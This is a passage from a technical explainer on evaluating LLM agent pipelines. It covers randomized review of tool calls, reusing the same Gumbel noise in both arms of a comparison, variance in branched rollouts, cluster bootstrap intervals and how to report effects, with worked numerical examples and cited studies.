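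The average is also taken over moments from runs in which a coin flip decides whether each call is reviewed. By the middle of such a run, about half of the earlier calls have been reviewed, so the agent may be in a better position than it would be in a deployment without reviews, and a worse one than if every call were reviewed.

The precision of an estimate depends on how often the agent uses the tool. This is most visible in ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone that scores each run by how closely it meets the task's requirements. Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 rollouts per agent on this benchmark and reported effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls. For GPT-5 nano, the estimated effect of reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group was +1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, the estimated effect of reviewing calls to the tool that builds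 a timestamp from a date and time was +6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6). For a rarely used tool that converts seconds to hours and minutes, the interval included large effects in both directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 never called that tool, so the effect of reviewing its calls can't be estimated from that agent's rollouts.

The timestamp result is also one of 49 results, and the intervals are not corrected for multiple tests. Its p-value is about 0.02, but a Bonferroni correction would require 0.001. Sawarni and colleagues treat such findings as candidates for a separate randomised trial with the comparison fixed in advance. The intervals also don't account for the fact that they chose the form of the ToolSandbox model after looking at diagnostics from the data.

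All three agents were small models, and two of them had a much more capable reviewer. GPT-5 nano ran with minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort, while GPT-6 Luna reviewed their calls with high reasoning effort. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger model doing some of the work rather than from a second look at each call. Having GPT-5 nano review its own proposals under the same coin flips would help separate these effects.

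## Reusing the same random numbers in both arms

An experimenter who controls the sampler can replay a particular run under an intervention by recording the run's random numbers and reusing them. This technique, which simulation researchers call common random numbers, can also reduce the number of rollouts a comparison needs.

### Sampling as a fixed function of the noise

In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler draws a number U(t) from the Gumbel distribution for every token t in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

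next token = the t that maximises log p(t) + U(t), where U(t) = −log(−log u) and u is uniform between 0 and 1

Over many draws of the noise, each token t appears with probability p(t), so the texts have the same distribution as with ordinary sampling. But once the noise is fixed, the text depends only on the model and its input.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens. An intervention raises the probability of token A from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of token B from 0.4 to 0.3. The sampler picks A if U(A) − U(B) is greater than a threshold, which is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 before the intervention and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 after it.

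| U(A) − U(B) | Share of draws | Token before | Token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −0.41 | 60% | A | A |
| Between −0.85 and −0.41 | 10% | B | A |
| Below −0.85 | 30% | B | B |

Any noise that gave A before the intervention is also above the lower threshold, so A stays A. With fresh noise, 18% of pairs would change from A to B (0.6 × 0.3), even though A has become more likely. With more than two tokens, the original token can be replaced only by one whose probability has grown by a larger factor or shrunk by a smaller one. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. Limiting the sampler to the most likely tokens, as top-p does, can violate it.

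### How shared noise saves rollouts

Let X and Y be the outcomes of two rollouts, one from each arm. The variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Independent rollouts have zero covariance. If shared noise makes the two rollouts tend to fail together, their covariance is positive and the difference between their outcomes varies less. The expected value of the average effect doesn't change, because each arm on its own still samples from its usual distribution.

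In the running example, suppose that one noise value decides the plan and another decides whether the executor fails. The saving then depends on which noise the two arms share:

| Shared noise | Failure becomes success | Success becomes failure | Rollouts per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 0.103 | 213 |
| Planner's only | 0.200 | 0.095 | 203 |
| Planner's, and executor's if the plans match | 0.122 | 0.017 | 91 |
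| Both models', whatever the plans | 0.105 | 0 | 67 |

In the last row, the edited instruction changes plan B to plan A in 30% of pairs and never does the reverse. Any noise that makes the executor fail after plan A also makes it fail after plan B, so 35% of those pairs turn from failure to success, which is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 of all pairs. Sharing only the planner's noise saves almost no rollouts, because most of the variation in this pipeline comes from the executor.

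The saving is larger for small effects. If the edit lowered the failure rate by only 0.0525, independent arms would need about 950 rollouts each, but arms that share all their noise would need about 142. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when few pairs change in the wrong direction, the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to 1/d instead of 1/d², where d is the effect size.

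To benefit from the pairing, the experimenter has to calculate the standard error from the differences within pairs. The formula for independent arms gives an interval that is too wide when paired outcomes are positively correlated and too narrow when they are negatively correlated. Sharing random numbers improves the estimate in the first case and makes it worse in the second. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) also states that positive correlation is needed, in a study of a simulated economy of learning agents where paired runs revealed differences that independent runs left inconclusive at the same budget.

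### Savings when one model replaces another

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) measured the saving for comparisons between models. It used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered each multiple-choice question in the MMLU benchmark ten times, with different noise each time. In the coupled condition, all the models shared the same noise within each repeat.

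For the two smallest models on college computer science, using the same random numbers took 40% fewer samples than independent sampling to estimate the accuracy gap with an error of about 0.034. The reduction was as much as 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different models, because their scores were almost uncorrelated even with the same random numbers.

Each of these answers was a single letter, so no later text could diverge. An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities for the four letters doesn't need to sample such answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results for school mathematics and programming problems, which are closer to what a pipeline does. An experiment that edits an instruction has an advantage over their comparisons because both arms use the same models, but the models read different text in each arm.

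Shared noise also changed a ranking by breaking a tie for first place. The six models each answered 500 chat questions ten times, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. With independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit version won 38.6% and 38.3% of their comparisons and tied for first place. With shared noise, they won 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model ranked first alone. The other four models kept their order.

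Corvelo Benz and colleagues also construct an example with three models in which the model with the lowest win rate under independent noise has the highest under shared noise. This can happen because a win rate counts ties the same as losses, and similar models tie more often when they share noise. If we subtract losses from wins, that model ranks first under both kinds of noise. An average effect is also a difference of this kind, so shared noise can't change its true value or sign.

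### What one run would have done

Chatzi and colleagues developed their method for questions about a single text. They store the state of the random number generator at every token, change one token and regenerate the rest with the same random numbers. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who reaches a magical island and ends in regret. They then changed her name to Maeve. With new random numbers, the story diverged within a few words. With the original ones, the text stayed the same past the end of the next sentence, but Maeve then wished for her lost love and the story ended happily.

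They also replaced random tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. For both Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B, the regenerated text was closer to the original with reused noise than with fresh noise. This shows that the method preserves wording, but not that the new text is what would have followed the replaced token, because nobody can observe that.

Ravfogel and colleagues handle the case where nobody stored the noise. Their algorithm, hindsight Gumbel sampling, randomly draws noise values from those that would have produced the observed text. In the two-token example, an observed B could have come from any difference below −0.41. A quarter of those draws give A after the intervention, so the answer is a 25% probability of A. Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to compare texts before and after changes to a model's internal representations or weights. They found unintended effects,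 such as an intervention on gender that also altered unrelated parts of the text.

The same reasoning applies to a run in which the planner drew plan B and the executor failed. If the noise behaves as in the last row of the table, the edited instruction would have changed the plan to A with probability 0.3/0.4 = 75%, and the executor would then have succeeded with probability 0.35/0.45 = 78%. The run would therefore have succeeded with probability 58%. With independent noise, the probability is 86.5%, the ordinary success rate of the edited pipeline.

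### What failure rates alone can establish

Separate rollouts of the two arms cannot distinguish between the two answers. The failure rates are 24% and 13.5%, so the share of runs that the edit turns from failure to success must exceed the share it turns from success to failure by 10.5 percentage points. The smallest possible share of rescued runs is 10.5%, which occurs if the edit breaks no runs. The largest is 24%, which occurs if the edit rescues every run that fails with the original instruction and breaks 13.5% of all runs.

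The chance that the edit would have made a randomly chosen failed run succeed is between 44% and 100%. More rollouts would give more precise estimates of the two failure rates but wouldn't narrow this range.

The range narrows if we assume that the two models' noise is independent and that the executor always gets the same result from the same plan and noise. The edit can then change the result only by changing the plan. The upper limit falls to 19%, which requires every run with plan B to switch to plan A (0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18) and a tenth of all runs to switch from A to B (0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01).

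Counterfactual stability for the planner rules out switches from A to B, but it doesn't determine what the executor would have done. Failure is a property of the executor's whole text, and the texts that fail after plan A may have nothing in common with those that fail after plan B. The same noise could therefore produce a failure after one plan and a success after the other. If no noise value led to failure after both plans, the edit would turn 13.5% of runs from failure to success and 3% from success to failure.

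According to Corvelo Benz and colleagues, PyTorch's default sampler implements the Gumbel-max method. Someone who runs models locally can therefore make the assumption true for their pipeline. The answer would still depend on that sampler as much as on the models.

### Matching tokens or matching meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) objects that matching noise token by token can preserve the token an agent chose but not its meaning. In the paper's example, an agent sees a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the alternative situation, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 means facing it. Noise that favoured the token "2" the first time favours it again, so the original agent's cautious choice makes the replayed agent appear brave. Token-by-token matching also has no noise to reuse for an option that didn't exist in the original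 situation.

Their alternative assigns each action a meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and infers the noise at that level. It then samples actions from the model in the new situation and gives more weight to those whose meaning fits. This requires only samples of text, so it also works with hosted models.

Pona and colleagues altered GPT-2 XL's representation of gender and checked whether the person's most likely profession changed in 250 short biographies by the model. It changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with their method. But their method is designed to preserve the profession, so the lower rate shows that it works as intended, not that its answers are more accurate. The experimenter also has to choose the categories. In the running example, A or B would be the natural way to classify plans, but classifying them as long or short could give a different answer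 about the same run.

### Keeping the noise aligned through a pipeline

Two arms that share a random seed can still receive different noise. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the sampler uses them in order. If the edited planner writes one more token than the original, the random numbers for all later tokens shift by one place. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes the same problem in disease simulations, where preventing one infection changes the order of later events. It solves the problem by calculating each random number from the identity of the event that uses it.

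Surio and colleagues reuse random numbers in both arms for a language model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They tie each token's random numbers to the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line, so a longer search query doesn't change the random numbers in the next turn. When they judged individual decisions by rerunning them with an alternative, using the same random numbers reduced the proportion of judgements with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. When the alternative query retrieved the same documents as the original, only 4.1% of the pairs had different outcomes.

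A planner and an executor could use the same scheme, with separate noise for each model call. Passing only text between them would help, because an executor that receives the same message with the same noise writes the same reply, even if the planner reasoned differently. But Surio and colleagues used a single model with a deterministic search tool. Under their method, the same noise also has unrelated effects once the messages differ, because position 40, for example, may hold a file name in one plan and a verb in the other.

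Small differences in next-token probabilities add up over a long text. Surio and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that two continuations match exactly. If these probabilities differ by at most 0.001 in total variation at every position, the limit is 37% for 500 tokens and 2% for 2,000.

If the intervention replaces a model, the old and new models may also have different vocabularies, so one model's noise has no natural assignment to the other's tokens. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to predict single characters, but this requires approximations that could change how well each model performs. Editing an instruction instead avoids this problem because each model is compared only with itself.

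A more basic obstacle is that customers of hosted models usually can't see or set the noise, and variation on the server can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. An experimenter could try to recover the noise by using an open model as a stand-in. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with student essays, treating them as if a language model had written them. Replaying the recovered noise made rewritten essays more similar to the originals. McNichols and colleagues caution that the results are counterfactuals under the stand-in model, not under the process that produced the essays, and the same would be true for a hosted planner.

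### Tests with more than one model

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly tested shared seeds across two language models in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*. A Gemma 4 12B agent handled customer-service requests while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the customer at temperature 0. The researchers made 18 comparisons between successive versions of the agent, using the same tasks and seeds.

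Outcomes of paired conversations correlated at 0.34 to 0.55 across all tasks, but at only −0.09 to 0.07 within a task. The pairing therefore removed variation in task difficulty but almost none of the sampling noise. The simulated customer's first message differed in 59% of pairs, despite a temperature of 0 and a fixed greeting from the agent. Pairs with identical first messages were no better matched afterwards, with a correlation of 0.04. These results are strong evidence against relying on a shared seed in such a pipeline, but they don't cover methods that tie the random numbers to each turn.

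To answer questions about a single run, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses a grid world in which a language model instructs two actors. It changes one actor's action, estimates the reward that would have followed and subtracts the reward in the original run. It then divides this effect between the agents' later decisions and the environment's response, and uses Shapley values to split the agents' part among them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) also models an agent together with its environment, using Gumbel noise for the agent's tokens and separate noise variables for the rest. Such results depend on the noise models for both the sampler and the environment, and an experimenter can't choose how the outside world generates its randomness.

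Experimenters who use hosted models can still run both arms on the same tasks, which produced all of the useful correlation in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. They can also share the randomness of simulated tools. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) gives rollouts of the same task the same schedule of tool failures and grading errors, while the model samples independently. If the schedule explains 20% of the variance in outcomes, sharing it lowers the variance of the difference between two rollouts by 20%. Each new pair needs a new schedule, because using one schedule for every pair would measure the effect only under that schedule.

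## Reporting an effect when rollouts branch

If the planner is slow or expensive, an experimenter can run it once and then run the executor several times on its plan. Drawing several continuations from one shared prefix in this way is called branching. It saves planner calls, but the rollouts are not independent, because they all share the strengths and weaknesses of the same plan. In the running example, 20 continuations of plan B fail about 45% of the time and give no information about plan A. The formula for independent rollouts would overstate the precision of an estimate from such data.

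### Variance between and within plans

Suppose the planner writes M plans and the executor runs K times on each. Let s_b² be the variance of the failure rate between plans, and s_w² the average variance of a single result within a plan. More runs on one plan give a better estimate of that plan's failure rate, but they can't change which plan the planner happened to write. The average of K results for a randomly drawn plan therefore has variance s_b² + s_w²/K, and averaging over M independent plans divides this by M:

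Var = s_b²/M + s_w²/(MK)

With the original instruction, 60% of plans have a failure rate of 0.10 and 40% have a rate of 0.45, so the between-plan variance is s_b² = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.35² = 0.0294. The within-plan variance is s_w² = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.2475 = 0.153. Their sum, 0.1824, is the variance of a single independent rollout.

Ten plans with 20 continuations each give a variance of 0.00294 + 0.00077, or about 0.0037. About 49 independent rollouts would give the same variance (0.1824/0.0037), so the 200 branched rollouts have an effective sample size of about 49.

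Survey researchers write this result in terms of the intraclass correlation ρ = s_b²/(s_b² + s_w²), the share of the variance that lies between plans. The effective sample size is MK/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which approaches M/ρ as K grows. In the example ρ is 0.16, so each plan counts as at most about six independent rollouts, however often the executor runs on it. Emadi (2026) derives the same limit of 1/ρ for parallel rollouts of long processes in *The Critical Horizon*.

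The correlation can be much higher in practice. In *SIPO*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on rollouts that branch like a tree, and measured the correlation between the final rewards of branches with a shared prefix. In 512 trees, it was 0.385 for a prefix of depth one and 0.594 for a prefix of depth four. By the formula above, one prefix would be worth at most 2.6 independent rollouts at depth one and 1.7 at depth four. A rise with depth makes sense, because a longer shared prefix leaves less to chance, but the intervals for the two figures overlap. Fu and colleagues do not calculate an effective sample size from these figures, because the number of branches varies and branches with different prefixes may also depend on one another.

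To estimate the two variances separately, an experimenter needs at least two continuations per plan. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an experimenter can't compute the noise floor from a design with a single run. The observed plan averages have an expected variance of s_b² + s_w²/K, so the experimenter has to subtract s_w²/K to estimate s_b². With K = 5, s_w²/K is 0.0306 out of a total of 0.0600, so about half of the observed variance between plans is noise from the executor. If the plans come from several tasks, the experimenter should first subtract each task's mean, as in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). Otherwise, differences in difficulty between tasks inflate the correlation.

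### Choosing the number of continuations

Let one plan cost c_u and one executor run cost c_d. A budget C then pays for M = C/(c_u + K c_d) plans per arm, and the variance becomes

(s_b² + s_w²/K)(c_u + K c_d)/C.

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on K: K s_b² c_d, which rises with K, and s_w² c_u/K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √( c_u s_w² / (c_d s_b²) ).

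If a plan takes four times as much compute as an executor run, the best number of continuations per plan is K = √(4 × 0.153/0.0294) = 4.6, or about 5. K doesn't need to be exact. For the same precision, three continuations take 4% more compute than five and ten take 16% more, but one takes 69% more and twenty take 65% more.

With K = 5, detecting the fall of 0.105 with 80% power takes 66 plans per arm instead of 213. The executor runs more often, 330 times per arm instead of 213, but the total cost is 44% lower because there are fewer plans. This advantage depends on the planner being expensive. If a plan costs the same as an executor run, the best K is about 2, and if it costs less than a third as much, the best K is 1, meaning no branching.

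### More tasks or more rollouts

These calculations apply to one task. An experimenter who wants the average effect over many kinds of task has a third source of variance, because the edit may help on some tasks and not on others. If both arms use the same N tasks, the variance of the estimated effect is

s_t²/N + s_b²/(NM) + s_w²/(NMK),

where s_t² is the variance of the true effect between tasks, and s_b² and s_w² now each add up the variances of the two arms.

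Miller (2024) applied the two-level version to tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with questions in place of plans. In one example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice then lowers the variance of the average score by a third, and more repeats can lower it by at most two thirds. Greedy decoding would not help, because it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

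Suppose the effect of the edited instruction has a standard deviation of 0.10 between tasks, and the other variances are those of the running example. With 10 tasks, 20 plans per task and arm, and 5 continuations per plan, the standard error is 0.038. Doubling the number of plans per task lowers it only to 0.035, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 0.027 with the same number of model calls. This is because adding tasks reduces all three terms, including s_t²/N, which more rollouts on the same tasks leave unchanged.

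Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, draw the same conclusion for a fixed number of runs. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that 83% of the variance lies between tasks, which is more than they measured for any agent (30% to 77%), but the reduction would still be 65% if the share were 50%. Another of their formulas divides by the total number of runs as though all were independent, a kind of pooling that Miller warns against.

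More rollouts are the better choice when the operator cares about one particular task or the experiment already includes every task of interest, because s_t² then drops out. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that sampling N of a benchmark's N₀ tasks multiplies the between-task term by 1 − N/N₀, so the term shrinks gradually as N approaches N₀. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used measured variances to divide a budget of calls on a multiple-choice benchmark. Its method first added questions, which accounted for 80% of the variance, and then added new wordings of the prompt once the questions ran out. A strategy that could only add questions stopped improving at that point.

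More rollouts also help when the effect is similar on every task. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that sampling noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two models trained from the same starting point, the question noise was about a sixth of the sampling noise, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer. Testing an edited instruction also involves comparing two similar systems, so the same may be true there, but a pilot is needed to check this.

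Tasks can also be related to each other. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants from each template. The standard deviation of the score between draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from 10. Software tasks from the same repository were much less alike than problems from the same template. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Template and repository therefore act as a fourth level above the task.

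### Resampling whole plans or whole tasks

The ordinary bootstrap resamples single rollouts, so it treats branched rollouts as independent. For 200 rollouts made up of 20 continuations from each of ten plans, its standard error is about 0.030 when the correct one is 0.061, and its nominal 95% interval contains the true failure rate only about two thirds of the time.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole plans instead. From the M plans in an arm, a program draws M at random with repeats allowed, keeps all the continuations of each chosen plan and calculates the failure rate. It does the same in the other arm, subtracts one rate from the other and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program shouldn't also resample the continuations within each plan, because the plan averages already include the noise from the continuations.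 With K = 5, doing so makes the standard error about 19% too large.

When the conclusion is about tasks in general, the program resamples whole tasks, keeping each chosen task's plans and continuations from both arms. In their retail experiment, Sawarni and colleagues instead treated all 2,280 runs as independent, although many repeat the same tasks. Their intervals are reasonable for the average over those tasks but may be too narrow for retail requests in general.

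Resampling can't make up for having too few plans. With the edited instruction, 35% of experiments with ten plans contain no plan B (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Every resampled set then also contains only plan A, so the interval leaves out the main risk. Qiu measured the effect of having too few sources. A nominal 95% interval from the cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For software tasks, the figure was 53% with two repositories and zero with one. Widening the ordinary interval by a design effect estimated from other data restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated sets of problems. An experimenter with few plans can similarly take s_b² from an earlier experiment on the same pipeline.

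When there are few units, a simpler remedy is to calculate one average per unit and use the t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal. Jarmak did this after one configuration of a coding agent beat another by an average of 0.054 on five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them. In three new runs per configuration, averaged within each task, the lead on that task disappeared and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to +0.0074.

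### Unequal branching

An experimenter may want to look more closely at plan B because it fails more often. If they sample 10 continuations of plan A and 30 of plan B, the expected number of failures is 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 in 40 rollouts, a raw failure rate of 0.3625. This is higher than the true rate of 0.24 because plan B makes up 75% of the rollouts but only 40% of the plans the planner writes. More rollouts in the same proportions would not correct the error.

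The repair is to weight each rollout by its plan's share divided by the number of continuations of that plan:

weight of a rollout from plan j = (share of plan j) / K_j

Each rollout from plan A gets a weight of 0.6/10 = 0.06, and each rollout from plan B gets 0.4/30 = 0.0133. The weighted failure rate is 1 × 0.06 + 13.5 × 0.0133 = 0.24. If the plans are M random draws from the planner, each has a share of 1/M, so the calculation is the same as averaging within each plan and then across plans.

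With these weights, running some plans more often can improve the estimate. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) derives a rule for dividing continuations among given prefixes when training a model. Each prefix gets a share proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its results, divided by the square root of the cost. For the failure rate in the example, the rule assigns 19 of 40 runs to plan A and 21 to plan B, which is less common but has more variable results.

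The same executor runs can also serve both arms if the executor sees only the plan and all versions of a plan work equally well. Replacing the shares with 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1 × 0.09 + 13.5 × 0.0033 = 0.135, the failure rate with the edited instruction. With 100 planner runs per instruction and 100 executor runs per plan, the standard error of the effect is about 0.027, compared with 0.055 for ordinary rollouts that use the same number of calls.

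The weights assume that the number of continuations doesn't depend on how they turned out. If an experimenter keeps running a plan until it fails, the last result is always a failure. A similar problem arises when an experimenter uses a recorded run to choose where to branch, then includes that run in the average. Fu and colleagues branched where the agent's text had been most surprising, then compared the original continuation with a fresh one from the same prefix. With rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each tree, the original scored 0.076 lower (interval 0.056 to 0.096). Pairs of fresh continuations, from a different set of trees, differed by only 0.0008. An experimenter who branches from a failed run should therefore leave the recorded failure out of the average.

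### Difference, ratio or distance

The same two failure rates can lead to very different numbers, depending on the measure:

| Measure | Running example |
|---|---|
| Difference in failure rates | −0.105 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.56 |
| Odds ratio | 0.49 |
| KL divergence, success and failure | 0.040 |
| KL divergence, four combinations of plan and result | 0.31 |

The difference is usually the most useful measure for an operator, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the number of failures avoided. It also averages correctly, since the mean of the differences on several tasks equals the difference between the mean rates. The ratio shows that the edit removes 44% of failures. A ratio is easier to grasp when failures are rare, but a ratio of 0.5 may mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.02% to 0.01%, so a report should also give the original rate.

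The odds of failure are the failure rate divided by the success rate, and the odds ratio compares them between arms. Readers often mistake it for the ratio of failure rates, which it is close to only when failures are rare. The odds ratio for the average rates can also differ from the odds ratio on every task. Suppose an edit lowers the failure rate from 0.20 to 0.06 on one task and from 0.80 to 0.50 on another. The odds ratio is about 0.25 on each task, but 0.39 for the average rates. The odds ratio is convenient for a single choice between two options, because its value at one temperature determines its value at any other. For example, an edit that multiplies the odds of choosing plan A by 6 at temperature 1 multiplies them by 6², or 36, at temperature 0.5. The odds ratio for failure of the whole pipeline doesn't follow this rule.

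KL divergence suits outcomes with several unordered categories, such as kinds of response. It is biased upward in small samples, and it depends on the choice of categories, as the last two rows of the table show, and on the order of the arms. With success and failure as the categories, the divergence is 0.034 from the edited arm to the original and 0.040 in the other direction. A report therefore has to name the categories and the direction. It should also list the change in each category, because the divergence doesn't show which categories became more common.

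Quantiles are useful for outcomes such as time or cost. If plan A always takes 2 minutes and plan B always takes 10, the edit lowers the mean from 5.2 minutes to 2.8. The median stays at 2 minutes and the 95th percentile at 10, but the 80th percentile falls from 10 minutes to 2. Reporting a single quantile could therefore hide the improvement (the median) or exaggerate it (the 80th percentile).

### An average carried by a few plans

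Suppose an edit to the executor's prompt has no effect on 95% of plans but raises the failure rate by 0.80 on the other 5%, perhaps because those plans contain a command that the executor now misreads. The right response would be to fix that kind of plan. But the average effect is an increase of 0.04, and an operator who reads only this figure might expect slightly worse performance on every plan.

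With ten plans, there is a 60% chance that none of them is affected, in which case the experiment shows no effect however many continuations are drawn. If exactly one of the ten is affected, the estimate is about 0.08, twice the true average. It takes 59 plans to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected plan. This is another reason to prefer more plans to more continuations.

A list or plot of the failure rate for each plan can reveal such a pattern, but with few continuations it also shows patterns that are due to chance. If 66 plans all have a true failure rate of 0.24 and the executor runs five times on each, there is a 59% chance that at least one plan fails four or more times. Before explaining why a plan does badly, the experimenter should run the executor on it again and judge the plan only on the new results.

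### One prefix or all prefixes

The effect for one prefix is a different quantity from the effect averaged over the prefixes that a pipeline produces. In the earlier variant where the executor also reads the instruction, giving it the edited version lowers the failure rate by 0.02 after plan A and by 0.20 after plan B. The average reduction is 0.092 over the plans that the planner writes under the original instruction, but only 0.038 over those it writes under the edited one. All four figures are correct, so a report has to specify which prefixes its figure is for.

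The two quantities also need different experiments. To explain a single recorded failure, the experimenter should sample only continuations of that run's prefix, because the variance between plans does not affect the estimate. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) finds the same asymmetry when estimating the value of particular pieces of reasoning during training. Sampling more continuations of each piece drives the estimation error towards zero, but sampling more pieces alone does not. For an average over the pipeline's ordinary prefixes, a single prefix provides only one sample, and the formula for the best K applies.

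When the change comes after the prefix, both arms can branch from the same plans. The relevant variance is then the variance of the effect between plans, 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0078. If each arm used its own plans, the two arms' variances between plans would add up to 0.036. The arms can't share plans when the experimenter edits the planner's instruction, because that edit changes the plans.

### A model report

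Suppose an experimenter runs the planner 120 times with each instruction and the executor five times on each plan, and the results match the true probabilities exactly. The control arm then has 144 failures in 600 rollouts and the edited arm has 81.

The noise floor must also account for the branching. A no-change comparison with 120 unchanged plans on each side must keep all continuations of a plan on the same side. This gives a range of ±0.062. Splitting individual rollouts at random would give ±0.048, which is too narrow.

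The executor reads only the plan, so the whole effect must pass through the plan's text. Part of the effect could still come from wording, if the edited instruction led to better versions of plan A or plan B. To calculate the part due to the change in how often each plan is chosen, the experimenter multiplies the change in plan A's share by the gap between the two plans' failure rates in the control arm, which gives −0.30 × 0.35 = −0.105. The rest of the effect is the change in the executor's failure rate within each plan type, averaged using each type's share in the edited arm.

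| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Edited planner instruction in place of the original, with both texts attached |
| Held fixed | The task, both models and their versions, the executor's prompt, the tools and the scoring rule |
| Temperature | Planner 1, executor 1, as in deployment |
| Design | M = 120 plans per arm, K = 5 executor runs per plan, fresh plans in each arm, one comparison fixed in advance |
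| Effective sample size | About 365 rollouts in the control arm and 436 in the edited arm, out of 600 each |
| Failure rates | 0.240 with the original instruction, 0.135 with the edited one |
| Average effect | −0.105, with a 95% interval from −0.159 to −0.051 by resampling whole plans |
| Noise floor | 95% of comparisons between two unchanged arms of this size within ±0.062 |
| Share of plan A | 60% with the original instruction, 90% with the edited one |
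| Effect through the choice of plan | −0.105 (−0.147 to −0.063), or 100% of the total |
| Effect through wording within each type of plan | 0.000 (−0.039 to +0.039) |
| Scope | An average over the plans this planner writes for this one task |
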